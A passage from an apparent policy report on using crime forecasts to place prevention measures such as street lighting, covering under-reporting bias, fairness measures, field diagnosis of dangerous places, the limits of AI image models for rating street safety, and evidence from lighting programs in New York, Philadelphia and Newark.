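A repair can still affect the records indirectly. If the new lamp post carries a camera, police may record offenses they would otherwise have missed. Better light may help witnesses see what happened, and residents who have seen the city fix something may become more willing to call the police. Suppose a street has 100 crimes a year and victims report 40 percent of them. After the repairs, it has 90 crimes and victims report half. Crime has fallen by 10 percent, but reports have risen from 40 to 45. If the police respond to that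 rise with more patrols, the repair has still started the loop.

*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, counts crimes and reports separately and lets trust in institutions affect the chance that a crime is reported. A real city cannot observe all its crimes, but it can label records that come from cameras and leave them out of the next forecast.

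### How sure a city needs to be

Some flagged streets will turn out not to be especially dangerous. How many such mistakes a city can accept depends on what it plans to do there. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged street is truly high-risk, $B$ the benefit of acting if it is, $C$ the cost of acting, and $H$ the harm to people on the street. The city should act when

$$p\times B > C+H$$

Suppose the benefit is worth 100 and the cost is 20. A response that does harm worth 40, perhaps a patrol that stops many people, is worthwhile only if $p$ is above (20 + 40) / 100, or 0.6. For a response that does no harm, the threshold is 20 / 100, or 0.2. A list on which four in ten streets are truly high-risk is therefore good enough for the harmless response but not for the patrol.

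The example keeps the cost and benefit the same to isolate the effect of harm. In practice they will differ, and a courteous patrol may do little harm, while a badly aimed lamp can keep people awake. A lamp may also be useful on a safe street, because people still walk there at night. If it is worth 10 on such a street, the rule becomes $100p+10(1-p)>20$ and the threshold falls to about 0.11.

Even with a low threshold, the city may have to choose among the streets that pass it. If 200 streets pass and there is money for 50 lamps, the city has to rank the streets by expected benefit. The accuracy of the ranking then matters again, because a lamp on the wrong street leaves a more dangerous one dark.

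Errors in the estimate of $p$ can also hurt particular neighborhoods. If a street's residents do not call the police, its true chance of 0.5 might appear to be only 0.1, and the city would then deny it a lamp even under the lower threshold.

### Who loses when the forecast is wrong

Akpinar and colleagues measured how much under-reporting could distort a forecast. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, using a survey of about 10,000 residents. Depending on the district, 13 to 33 percent of victims had told the police. The researchers trained a self-exciting model on the reported crimes alone and had it flag 50 one-square-kilometer cells a day.

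The district of Usaquén had the highest share of crime victims in the city, at 18 percent, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13 percent. The model flagged only about a fifth as many hot spots there as actually existed. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, it flagged about a quarter too many. A cell in another low-reporting district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A weighted average of past crimes had much the same bias, so a city can't avoid the problem by using a simpler forecast.

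People in Kennedy have reason to complain about receiving too many flags if a flag brings searches and fines, but if it brings lamps, people in Usaquén have reason to complain, because they have more crime and receive less help. A different measure of fairness captures each complaint. Suppose a city has two districts, each with 1,000 streets, of which 100 are truly high-risk. In North, where residents often call the police, the forecast flags 80 of the high-risk streets and 50 others. In South, where residents seldom call, it flags 40 of the high-risk streets and 10 others.

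| Measure | North | South | Most relevant when a flag brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of lower-risk streets that the forecast flags | 5.6% | 1.1% | punishment |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged streets that are not high-risk | 38% | 20% | punishment |
| False negative rate: share of high-risk streets that the forecast misses | 20% | 60% | help |
| False omission rate: share of unflagged streets that are high-risk | 2.3% | 6.3% | help |

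The forecast treats North worse by the first two measures and South worse by the last two. Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit that University of Chicago researchers released in 2018, includes a "fairness tree" chart that directs users to different measures for punitive and assistive uses. A city that can help only a few places will miss most of the streets in need, so the false negative rate will be high everywhere. The fairness question is whether that rate is similar across districts.

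Patrols can be both a help and a burden. Fitzpatrick and colleagues regard protection from crime as a public service and argue that places with greater needs should get more of it. On that view, it is also unfair when a dangerous street never gets a patrol. A city that sends patrols should check for both kinds of error, sending them where they aren't needed and failing to send them where they are.

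Another common standard, demographic parity, would give each racial group a share of patrols that matches its share of the population. This can limit the burden of policing on any one group, but it is a poor rule for placing street lamps because it ignores whether one group's streets are darker or more dangerous.

An audit that treats police records as the truth can overlook every high-risk street the forecast missed. In South, the 60 missed streets may be the ones where nobody calls the police. The records would then show only 40 high-risk streets, all flagged by the forecast, and the false negative rate would appear to be zero. The city needs evidence from outside the police database to find the other 60.

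### Checks before the money is spent

The easiest check is which crimes the forecast counts. Crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft, are safer to use than offenses that officers mostly discover themselves. But the best-recorded crime may not be the one the city wants to prevent, and a map of car thefts may not show where people get robbed. The analyst can map several crime types separately and look for streets that rank high on more than one.

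The city should also ask for a full list of the model's other inputs, because a forecast about places can still use data on police activity. Akpinar and colleagues describe a forecast in Shreveport, Louisiana, whose predictors for each 400-foot cell included recent juvenile arrests and whether people on probation or parole lived there. A vendor may call a model "environmental" because it uses bars and bus stops, even though it also uses arrests or calls about drugs. Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University told the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues had kept arrests and other police-generated variables out of a model for predicting victimization.

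A risk terrain model's risk values are estimated from recorded crimes, even when none of its predictors come from police data. Some of its environmental data may also have gaps. The Chicago burglary model used residents' requests to fix street lights, so a district where people had given up asking could look well lit.

Victim surveys can reveal differences in reporting, but few are large enough to describe a single neighborhood. They also have errors of their own. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, reports that only about 49 percent of the people selected for the 2024 US survey answered it. The wording of the questions also affects the results. The old questionnaire produced a rate of 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households in 2024, while the redesigned one produced 138.0, according to Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates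 from the NCVS, 2025*. About 10 of the extra 40 were acts of vandalism, which the old total left out.

In their simulation, Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's crime reports by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in many districts closer to the truth, but it did not reliably place them in the right cells. Suppose two streets have 10 and 8 burglaries, and victims in the district report 20 percent of them. By chance, the police hear about 1 on the first street and 3 on the second. Dividing by 0.2 gives 5 and 15. The total of 20 is close to the true 18, but a streetlight placed using these estimates would go to the second street, which had fewer burglaries.

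Hospitals can supply the locations of violent incidents that the police never heard about. In Cardiff, Wales, emergency department staff ask assault patients where the attack took place, and the hospital shares the anonymized answers with the police and the city. These records miss people who don't seek treatment, and they don't cover theft.

An audit can also compare each neighborhood's crime reports with those of similar neighborhoods. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses machine learning to find the matches. An area whose reports differ from those of its matches should be examined further, but it may just have a different crime problem, and according to the paper, the difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

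Some developers try to remove bias from the model itself. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) tried this on ResourceRouter, the patrol software sold by SoundThinking, which employs two of the researchers. They repeatedly removed predictors closely associated with race or ethnicity and retrained the model. In four police agencies, accuracy did not change significantly. The predictors they removed most often were the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median household income.

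That result is only partly reassuring, because the researchers measured accuracy against recorded crime, so the test could not detect crimes missing from the records. They also explain that the method needs overlapping predictors, so that those that remain can supply the information lost with those removed. Patrols guided by the new model may therefore go to many of the same places as before. For a lighting program, removing the poverty rate could even do harm if that rate helps to identify streets where people need help but seldom call.

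The most direct test is to visit a random sample of streets that the forecast did not flag. In the invented city, about 2 percent of North's unflagged streets and 6 percent of South's are high-risk. Inspectors who visited 50 in each district would find about one in North and three in South, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they visited 300 in each, they would find about 7 and 19, much stronger evidence that the forecast is missing high-risk streets in South. A city that cannot make 600 visits could start in the districts with the fewest calls and ask residents which streets they avoid after dark.

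## Finding out why a place is dangerous, with the people who know it

A forecast can identify a block, and some forecasts list the features that make it look risky, but that isn't enough information to choose a repair. Risk terrain modeling (RTM) gave bus stops in Chicago a relative risk value of 1.29 for burglary. This is a reason to inspect a stop but not to remove it, because the stop may just be near whatever causes the burglaries.

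Suppose a city has 200 street corners, and 40 of them have a shop that sells alcohol late at night. Corners with a shop average five robberies a year and the others average one, whether or not they have a bus stop. Bus routes tend to go where the shops are, so 30 of the 40 shop corners have a stop, compared with 40 of the other 160. Corners with stops therefore average 2.7 robberies a year, and those without average 1.3. A model with no data on the shops would give bus stops a relative risk value of about 2.1, even though removing every stop would not prevent any robberies.

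### One bus stop, three explanations

A stop can also contribute to robberies, in more than one way. These are three possible explanations for a cluster of robberies around a bus stop:

| Explanation | What a visitor might find | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers wait alone where robbers can hide | An alley or overgrown lot, broken lamps, no open shopfronts | Fix the lamps, clear the hiding places or move the stop |
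| A crowd gives thieves cover | Several bus lines, a narrow pavement, bags and phones snatched at rush hour | Widen the pavement or spread out the queues |
| The stop is next to the real problem | Victims who had just left a bar or a check-cashing shop, few of them bus passengers | Work with the business and leave the stop alone |

More lighting might help in the first case. In the second, there are already plenty of witnesses.

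Researchers writing in ACCESS Magazine reported that ten of Los Angeles's thousands of bus stops accounted for 18 percent of the 3,111 crimes transit police recorded at the city's stops in 1994 and 1995. Serious crimes mostly happened at isolated stops, while pickpocketing and petty theft were common at overcrowded ones. Some stops had far more crime than others nearby on the same bus line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of passengers.

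The researchers also compared high-crime and low-crime stops downtown, 60 in all, to see how they differed. Liggett, Loukaitou-Sideris and Iseki report in a later paper, *Bus Stop-Environment Connection*, that crime rates were higher near alleys, liquor stores, check-cashing shops and vacant buildings. *Exploring the Conditional Effects of Bus Stops on Crime* (2014) found that the link between stops and crime was stronger in commercial and industrial areas and weaker among dense housing. Giving every stop in a city the same risk value hides these differences.

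*Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried to get closer to cause and effect by matching census tracts in New York and Chicago that had similar residents, using about 30 measures such as age, income and education. It then compared violent crime between tracts with many bus stops, abandoned buildings or other structures and tracts with few or none. Abandoned buildings were associated with more violence in both cities, especially nearby. The effect was stronger in Chicago, though it had weakened there by 2018 to 2022. Bus stops had a very local effect in New York and a more widespread one in Chicago. The researchers conclude that no single remedy will suit every place.

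Tracts matched on their residents can still differ in other ways. A tract with many bus stops probably has more shops and visitors too, so its "bus stop effect" may partly be a shop effect, as in the invented city. Visitors also raise a crime rate calculated per resident, a weakness that Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are better evidence than a plain risk value, but they still can't explain the robberies at a particular stop.

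### From a flagged block to a named job

Police and their partners often organize this kind of investigation with the SARA cycle (scanning, analysis, response and assessment). John Eck and William Spelman developed it in 1987 through their work in Newport News, Virginia, according to Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*. It builds on Herman Goldstein's problem-oriented policing, in which police look for the cause behind repeated incidents instead of treating each one as new.

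*The SARA Model*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, begins with scanning, which means identifying a recurring problem and confirming that it is real. A forecast can do part of this. Analysis includes forming a working hypothesis about the cause. The response plan lists who is responsible for each part, and assessment checks whether they carried out the plan and whether it met its goals. The stages don't always run in order. The College of Policing points out that analysis may lead a team to redefine the problem it started with.

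The invented block from earlier, with its bus stop, late-night shop and overgrown lot, had about 60 crime reports last year. An analyst starts by sorting them by type, hour and exact spot. Suppose 25 were thefts from cars, 18 were fights, 14 were robberies and three were something else. The car thefts happened after midnight at the far end of the street, the fights at the shop's door around closing time, and 11 of the 14 robberies beside the lot between nine and midnight. The single red mark on the crime map therefore covers three separate problems, each with its own place and hours. To find the exact spots, the analyst may have to read the officers' written reports, since a database often records only the nearest address or corner.

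The next step is to visit at the hours when the crimes occur. The Los Angeles researchers counted light poles by day and were reluctant to work at the stops after dark, so they never learned whether the lamps worked. A city worker with the same worry could go with a colleague or ask the shopkeeper to come along. Visiting a similar block with little crime also helps. If that block has just as many dead lamps, the lamps alone probably don't explain the robberies.

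Many cities base the visit on crime prevention through environmental design (CPTED). Zahm's guide for police, *Using Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design in Problem-Solving* (2007), reduces the approach to one question, "why here?", and three design aims: controlling access, letting people see and be seen, and showing who is in charge of a space. In one of the guide's examples, robbers attack people using a bank's cash machine after dark, hiding around the corner in the unlit area by the drive-through windows. The bank puts up a fence at the corner of the building to separate the hiding place from the machine. In another, vandals keep painting graffiti on the back of an office building next to a skating rink. Part of the solution is for the rink to stop readmitting skaters who go outside, which an inspector who looked only at the painted wall would not think of.

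The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Using CPTED for Problem Solving at a Building or Facility* recommends that auditors of a single building examine crime data and the building's plans and policies before the visit. On site, they review the floor plan and site plan before observing. Some organizations use a checklist, such as the *CPTED Assessment* from LISC, a US nonprofit that finances community development. Its yes-or-no items include whether public paths are clearly defined. A checklist makes it harder to overlook something, but an auditor can fill one in without learning anything about the robberies, and a missing sign counts as a fault even on a street where nobody has been robbed.

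The auditor then has to ask people. The shopkeeper may know who waits by the lot, and a bus driver may have noticed passengers crossing the road to avoid it. Residents can also fill gaps in the police records. When the Los Angeles researchers surveyed 212 riders at the ten worst stops, almost a third said they had been victims of crime on a bus or at a stop in the previous five years.

The team can now write down a causal hypothesis specific enough to test. The robbers might wait behind the weeds, where the broken lamps leave it dark, and take phones from passengers who have just left the bus. If so, most victims should have come from the bus, and robberies should be rare after the last bus. If most victims instead came out of the shop carrying cash, clearing the weeds might only move the robbers to the next doorway.

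The team waits until then to choose a measure and decide who will carry it out. If the bus hypothesis holds up, the team should have the vegetation on the lot cut back and the lamps fixed. The lot may have a private owner, the lamps may belong to a utility and the stop may belong to a transit agency. The ACCESS article criticizes transit agencies for typically not seeing the area around a bus stop as their responsibility. The plan should therefore name the person who will fix each lamp and the date by which it should work.

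### Whether photographs can replace the visit

Visiting hundreds of blocks is slow, so researchers have long audited streets from photographs. For the health study *Neighborhood Physical Disinvestment and Incident Diabetes*, auditors answered 53 questions about Google Street View images at each of about 1,000 locations per city in four cities. The latest available images dated from 2007 to 2023, and a vacant lot photographed in 2007 may have a house on it by now. Most street-view images are also taken during the day, so they are a poor way to find broken streetlights.

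Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, could make such audits much cheaper, but their accuracy depends on the question. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026) tested three models on seven features of streets, buildings and neighborhoods. In images from Beijing, the models found only 4.8 to 23.7 percent of the road damage. Their balanced accuracy, which averages success on damaged and undamaged roads, was 50 to 55 percent. Always answering "no damage" would score 50 percent, and predicting damage from labeled photographs of nearby stretches of road scored 72 percent. For curb ramps in Seattle, the city's own register did at least as well as the images. Photographs were more useful for identifying a building's type and function. Tan used small, inexpensive models, and the leading models of late 2026 may detect more.

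In the same study, when Tan gave the models a written record that contradicted the reference data, their answers usually moved toward the record. If a city includes a block's crime history with its photograph, a model may therefore repeat that history as a description of the street. Models that are better at interpreting images may still have this problem.

Asking a model how safe a street looks is riskier than asking whether a window is broken. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (Beneduce, Lepri and Luca, 2025) compared four models' judgments with people's ratings of street images from 56 cities. People's ratings put 51 percent of the images in the unsafe class, but the models put only 5.5 to 24.9 percent in it. The models' F1 scores, which combine how many safe images a model finds with how often it is right to call an image safe, were 65 to 69 percent. Calling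 every image safe would score about 66 percent on a set with this mix, before any averaging by city. The models did rank cities in roughly the right order, so they were responding to the pictures.

Even if the models agreed perfectly with the raters, they would only reproduce what the raters thought of a photograph, not measure the amount of crime. The models associated safety with greenery, good upkeep and a residential character, and danger with deterioration and poor lighting. Peeling paint may show only that the owner has little money. An audit that treats it as a sign of crime would flag poor streets because they are poor, and could miss a prosperous shopping street with hundreds of thefts. If the city responds by repainting, the mistake wastes some money, but if it passes the same scores to the police, residents could face extra suspicion because of the state of their houses.

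The wording of a prompt can build in the assumption that graffiti or darkness causes crime. *CrimeMind* (2025), a simulation of urban crime, asked a model to rate street images on a scale where heavy graffiti means "strong territorial markings" and the worst lighting "encourages crime." A low score on that scale is therefore not evidence that either one causes crime.

Place names can also bias a language model's safety ratings. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven language models how safe it was to walk alone at night in 186 neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, without showing them any images. Adding a neighborhood's name lowered its rating more where more residents were Black (in Chicago) or Hispanic (in Los Angeles). In Chicago, the Black share of the population and the violent crime rate were too closely correlated to separate their effects. In Los Angeles,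 the bias remained in all seven models after the researchers accounted for crime and income. The names also gave the models real information about crime, so hiding them removed the accuracy along with the bias.

Scores are unstable too. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), Tan compared repeated Street View images of unchanged streets in five US cities. A new photograph shifted a street's scores by two-thirds of the average difference between two streets in the same city. On one Oakland street, bare trees and an overcast sky moved the scores by 1.08 points out of ten. About half of the shift came from the scoring itself, and averaging over different question orders could remove it. Tan concludes that the scores can support comparisons between groups of streets, but can't show whether a particular street has improved.

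A model can sensibly make a first list of visible facts, such as where there is seating or vegetation, for people to check. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025), which tested models on scenes from Montreal, suggests this division of work and recommends letting residents contest the labels. A boarded window in a photograph is a good reason to visit and ask the neighbors who uses the house and when, which the photograph can't show.

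### How Newark brings residents' accounts to the map

The Newark Public Safety Collaborative, in New Jersey, shows crime maps to people who might be able to answer that kind of question. Rutgers University's School of Criminal Justice launched it in 2018 and runs it in partnership with the mayor's office. Its method, Data-Informed Community Engagement (DICE), combines RTM with residents' explanations of why crime happens at the mapped places.

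The police supply crime data, and Rutgers analysts turn it into maps and reports. Rutgers-Newark's *Newark Public Safety Collaborative Awarded $3 Million Federal Grant* describes sharing data "bi-weekly" with 45 community organizations, as well as city agencies and the police. During the collaborative's early work, partners met monthly to discuss the results, according to the chapter *Data-informed community engagement* (2021). Later accounts call the meetings bimonthly, which can mean twice a month or every two months. The partners also include hospitals, property developers and other companies. *The Data-Informed Community Engagement (DICE) Approach to Public Safety* (Minster, 2024), a National League of Cities article, reports that 45.5 percent of the partners were community-based organizations by May 2024.

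*Reimagining Justice with Data-Informed Community Engagement*, from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes meetings that begin with crime trends and RTM maps. The group then discusses why crime is concentrated near certain places and what its members could do about it. Coordinators also talk to residents outside the meetings. The organizers call the resulting explanations "risk narratives." These are the working hypotheses of the SARA cycle, suggested by a larger group. The National Criminal Justice Association published an account of one meeting where more than two dozen people, most of them not police officers, discussed street lights and why corner stores attracted crime.

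The maps had shown rising violence around several of these stores. Residents went there to socialize and buy hot food, but disputes also broke out. Closing the stores might have removed a place where people fought, but residents would have lost somewhere to eat. In *Newark, New Jersey* (Linkhart, 2025), Alejandro Giménez-Santana, who helps direct the collaborative, described what happened at one store. The utility company improved the lighting, city inspectors enforced business rules, and residents discussed how the store could better serve an area with little fresh food. Most of this was supportive, unless the inspectors relied on fines.

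The data showed that car thieves were often taking vehicles that drivers had left idling in shopping streets. Partners put up posters to warn drivers, designed by the winners of a local contest. The collaborative later showed its analysis to students, who suggested a digital campaign, according to its *Newsletter #33*.

Other partners have sent outreach workers to walk with children along risky routes to school and have adopted vacant lots, as Joel Caplan, one of the method's developers, describes in *Combining Data and Community Resources to Reduce Crime at Risky Places*. The utility has replaced street lights in areas the analysts identified. The federal grant set aside a third of its money for three neighborhood groups: Unified Vailsburg Services Organization, Newark Community Solutions and Lincoln Park Coast Cultural District. Such funding matters because an organization that helps diagnose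 a problem may not have the staff to address it.

A risk narrative can still be wrong. Shopkeepers at a meeting might blame the teenagers outside a store partly because no teenagers are there to disagree. The Lincoln Park group has held two sessions with local students to hear about their experience. The analyst can also check a narrative against when crimes happen there and what types they are.

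### What Newark's results can support

The accounts agree well on how the collaborative works and what its partners did, but the evidence that this reduced crime is much weaker. The Rutgers-Newark article says the collaborations helped reduce crime in the city by 40 percent. It also reports that, after the poster campaign, motor vehicle theft fell by over 40 percent in the last three months of a year. That is one type of crime over one season, and the article gives no figure for a comparison area.

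Giménez-Santana told Linkhart that a later effort against car theft cut thefts by close to 80 percent in one neighborhood. Across Newark, car theft fell by 37 percent between the first 11 months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. If the two figures cover the same period, car theft fell much more in that neighborhood than in the city as a whole. But car theft in Newark had more than doubled from 2021 to 2023, during a national wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts, so some of the drop may have come from that wave passing. A very good result from one neighborhood is also weak evidence without the results from the others.

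Some of the most impressive figures come from different programs. Minster credits DICE with a 35 percent reduction in gun violence, among other results from a study of five cities. In Gov1's *Why data-informed community engagement is crime prevention and policing reimagined*, Caplan attributes a 35 percent fall in Newark gun crime to an earlier federally funded study. That study provided the case for launching the collaborative, so its result can't be evidence of what the collaborative's meetings achieved.

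Several programs might deserve credit for Newark's decline in homicides. The city had 28 homicides in 2025, the fewest since 1953, according to New Jersey 101.5's *As homicides drop to historic lows, Newark doubles down on community policing* (2026), but homicides were falling nationally too. What Works Cities' *A Group Approach to Violence Prevention* credits a coalition of more than 50 partners with the decline in 2024. A two-year evaluation that UCLA Luskin (2026) describes links reductions in violent crime to the Newark Community Street Team, whose outreach workers mediate disputes. The collaborative may have helped, but the citywide totals can't show how much.

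### A parking lot in Dallas

The Child Poverty Action Lab, a Dallas nonprofit, brought RTM to Texas. In 2019 it used the method to identify a vacant parking lot at Malcolm X Boulevard and Marburg Street as the center of violent crime in southeast Dallas. It worked with local groups, including the United Peoples Coalition and Better Block, to turn the lot into a community plaza with summer camps, family events and mutual aid. The lab had also done the analysis for a mayoral task force on safety, which helped prompt the city's own spending on violence reduction.

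Minster reports that crime in the area fell 23 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with 5 percent across the city. For every 100 crimes in 2019, the area had 77 in 2021, about 19 percent fewer than the 95 expected from the citywide trend. Arrests fell by 59 percent, so the improvement did not depend on arresting more people.

This is better evidence than a before-and-after figure alone, but the lab chose the lot because it was the worst place in the area. Crime at such a place often falls somewhat even if nobody does anything, because a very bad year is partly chance. The pandemic also changed who was on the streets between 2019 and 2021. It would be fairer to compare the lot with other Dallas lots that were just as violent in 2019 and stayed vacant.

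## Street lighting

If the robberies on a block happen where the street is dark, the obvious remedy is to light it. Researchers have studied lighting in a randomized trial in New York and in several citywide upgrades, with mostly encouraging results. But when British councils switched lights off, there was little apparent effect on crime.

### How light could prevent crime or help offenders

A lamp makes a robber easier for a bystander, an officer or a camera to see, and lets a pedestrian notice somebody waiting ahead and cross the road. Vital City's *50 Years of Evidence*, a review by Aaron Chalfin, who worked on the main American studies, describes two less direct effects. People who feel safer may spend more time outside in the evening, so more people are around to notice trouble, as Jane Jacobs described. New lights may also show that somebody looks after the place, which could discourage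 crime even by day.

Light can help offenders too. A thief can see a laptop on a back seat or pick out the most vulnerable person on the street, and more people outside means more targets as well as more witnesses. Mitre-Becerril, Tahamont and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Can Deterrence Persist?* that any deterrent effect could also wear off, because offenders might at first take new lights as a sign that police are watching and later learn that nobody is watching.

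Clock changes show that light itself affects crime. Vital City's *How to Get It Done*, a guide for policymakers, cites an American study in which an extra hour of evening daylight reduced robberies by 7 percent. But daylight is far brighter than a street lamp, and the extra hour comes when many people are on their way home.

### The New York experiment

The only randomized trial of street lighting took place in New York's public housing in 2016. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design*, started with a police list of 80 of the city's 340 developments that had high crime and seemed to need more light. They paired developments of similar size and outdoor nighttime crime rates, and randomly chose one from each pair to receive lights. They later dropped one pair because its control development had also received lights, which left 39 lit developments.

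The city had 397 mobile light towers. Each chosen development got at least two, and the rest were assigned by a random draw scaled to the size of the grounds. The towers shone from sunset to sunrise for six months, starting in early March. Each produced about 600,000 lumens, compared with 5,000 to 35,000 for a standard street light.

The researchers counted murders, robberies, felony assaults, burglaries, grand larcenies and vehicle thefts. A typical development had only about three of these crimes outdoors at night in six months, so a simple comparison was very imprecise. The lit group had 12 percent fewer of these crimes than the control group, with a standard error of 19 percent, so the true effect could easily have been zero.

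The researchers had expected this problem, which is why they randomized the number of towers as well. Their main analysis left out the control group and compared lit developments with one another, using a model of the form

$$\log(\text{expected crimes})=\alpha+\beta\log(\text{towers per block})+\text{other factors}$$

Developments with more light towers for their size had less crime. The model's estimated reduction on the grounds was 59 percent, or about two fewer crimes per development every six months.

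When the researchers also counted crimes within two blocks of the grounds, the reduction was 36 percent. They call this a minimum because it allows for crime that moved nearby, but an estimate from 39 developments could still be too high by chance. A check on the control developments, which received no towers, supports the estimate. Each was paired with a development that had a randomly assigned dose of light, and that dose did not predict crime in the control development.

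The effect on total crime was much smaller. Only about 11 percent of serious crimes in the developments happened outdoors at night, so a 36 percent reduction in those crimes lowers the total by about 4 percent (0.36 × 0.11).

The city had planned to remove the towers after six months, but residents supported them and they stayed for at least three years. Mitre-Becerril and colleagues estimate that serious outdoor crime on the grounds fell by 45 percent at night over that period. Arrests fell by 28 percent, so the lights did not reduce crime by putting more people in jail. The reduction in arrests faded over time, but the reduction in crime held steady. The researchers found no clear effect on minor offenses.

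In another analysis, which included the control group, each additional tower per 125,000 square feet reduced serious outdoor nighttime crime by 19 percent. At that rate, the researchers' reported average of seven towers on 700,000 square feet would reduce it by about 23 percent, which is still a large effect but only about half the main estimate.

Serious outdoor crime also fell by 39 percent during the day. Part of that drop may be in nighttime crimes that victims discovered and reported the next morning. The towers were also tall and conspicuous, and workers refueled them every day, so they may have given the impression that somebody was watching, which ordinary lamp posts are unlikely to do.

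### Philadelphia's citywide upgrade

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Philadelphia replaced dim yellow sodium lamps with LEDs in 34,374 street lights on 13,275 street segments, about a third of the city's total. The abstract of a study of the upgrade, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Can Enhanced Street Lighting Improve Public Safety at Scale?* (2025), reports that at night, outdoor street crime fell by 15 percent and outdoor gun violence by 21 percent.

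Crews could not replace every lamp at once, so the researchers could compare newly lit streets with streets still waiting. If crime fell from 20 incidents to 14 on a newly lit street, and from 20 to 17 on similar streets still waiting, the researchers would attribute half of the six-incident drop to the new lights.

This comparison works only if crime on both sets of streets would otherwise have followed the same trend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that nighttime crime and crash data helped decide which neighborhoods came first, and that the lights would be brighter where gun violence had increased. Violence often falls anyway on streets chosen after an unusually violent period. Gun violence was also falling across the city, perhaps fastest in the neighborhoods where it had been worst, and other violence prevention programs may have been working in the same places.

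Indoor crime did not fall faster on the newly lit blocks than on others, according to the Washington Examiner's *City lights and crime*. This is some evidence that those blocks were not simply improving faster overall, though a program aimed at street shootings could have reduced outdoor crime without affecting indoor crime. Outdoor crime also fell somewhat during the day, which could mean that the new lights worked as a sign of care, or that something else caused part of the decline.

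The researchers found no sign that crime had moved. Police1's *Can street lights reduce shootings?* reports that crime fell by 3.25 percent on adjacent streets.

Accounts of the lights' citywide effect differ. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, attributes 5 percent of the citywide drop in gun violence to the lights. The abstract also gives a figure of 5 percent, but describes it as about a sixth of a 31 percent decline. The two accounts agree only if both mean that the lights lowered gun violence by about five of the 31 percentage points.

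The researchers also interviewed residents of violent neighborhoods, many of whom had set their own curfews or avoided badly lit blocks. If better light lets people go out in the evening, it benefits them even where crime stays the same. Philadelphia finished the conversion in October 2025 after replacing more than 130,000 lights, according to 6abc's *Philadelphia streetlight project complete amid effort to revamp 130K lights across city* (2025). No streets still waiting for new lights remain for comparison, so it will be harder to measure whether the effect lasts.

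### Washington, Dallas and the older studies

Washington, DC, also replaced its street lights with LEDs, mainly to save energy and improve service. Crime at night fell, mostly crimes committed for money. The evidence that gun crime fell is weaker. The effect lasted at least a year, and crime did not move to adjacent streets or other times of day. Vital City reports a similar fall in Mesa, Arizona.

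Wheeler's *Analysis of LED street light conversions on firearm crimes in Dallas, Texas*, by contrast, compared gun crimes by night and by day as the city converted its lamps, and found no compelling evidence of a reduction. Chalfin's review suggests that gun crimes were too rare there for the study to detect an effect like Philadelphia's, and that lighting may matter less in a city where people mostly drive. Comparing night with day would also understate the benefit of new lights if they reduce daytime crime as well, as they seem to have done in New York.

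A 2022 review led by the criminologist Brandon Welsh found that lighting reduced crime by an average of 14 percent across 21 studies. Results for America's *Crime Prevention through Enhanced Street Lighting* (2025) notes that the reduction was clear for property crime but not for violence. New York's result is unusual because assaults and robberies made up 72 percent of the outdoor nighttime crimes in that trial.

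In an earlier review, *Effects of Improved Street Lighting on Crime*, Welsh and Farrington (2008) found that crime fell no more at night than by day, but they still recommended better lighting. Their result fits the idea that new lamps reduce crime by showing that an area is cared for, but it could also occur if the lit areas had been improving for other reasons. Marchant and Norman (2025), who studied lighting and crime in Leeds, England, cite earlier American and British reviews that found no benefit.

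### Newark and the use of forecasts

Newark comes closest to using a crime forecast to place its lights. In 2018 the local utility, PSE&G, had money to replace about 2,200 old street lights. It was a member of the Newark Public Safety Collaborative, whose analysts matched violent crime records with lamp post locations to find the posts in the highest-risk areas. According to Results for America's *Reducing crime through street lighting improvements* (2026), crews started with those streets in 2019 and had upgraded 1,500 lights by 2021.

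It is unclear how much risk terrain modeling (RTM), the collaborative's usual method, contributed to the lighting project. The collaborative's director told PBS that the project matched lamps with records of past crime. A simple count of those crimes might have produced much the same list.

The Newark Public Safety Collaborative's *Can Enhanced LED Street Lighting Contribute to Reduce Nighttime Violent Crime?* reports that violent crimes at night fell from 60 to 39, or 35 percent, within 200 feet of the upgraded lamps, roughly the reach of their light. They did not fall near lamps that crews had not yet replaced. The paper also reports no increase between 200 and 750 feet away, indoors, or during the day.

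These numbers are small. If the upgrades had made no difference, a change this large would still happen by chance about one time in 25. The collaborative notes that there were no homicides near the new lights, but at most three of the original 60 crimes were homicides, since the other 57 were assaults and robberies. Crews began with the most dangerous places, where some improvement was likely anyway, and much of the work took place during the pandemic. The collaborative both helped choose the sites and measured the results.

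The reduction in Newark lasted only about six months, according to Vital City. A city needs to know why before it buys lamps that will stand for 15 years. The effect in New York may have lasted longer because the towers there were much brighter and more noticeable, but Newark's small numbers make it hard to tell.

In September 2026, Rutgers University-Newark's *Rutgers-Newark Study Finds Brighter Street Lighting Reduced Violent Crime Nearly 46 Percent* reported a larger effect, including a 58 percent reduction in burglaries. An evaluation by researchers outside the partnership would make these figures more convincing.

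The other projects relied less on forecasts:

| Place | Basis for choosing sites |
|---|---|
| New York | Police list of high-crime developments, then a random draw |
| Philadelphia | Nighttime crime, crashes and other data set the order of a citywide upgrade |
| Washington | Citywide upgrade, mainly to save energy |
| Dallas | Wider LED conversion instead of new lights at the hot spots analysts had suggested |
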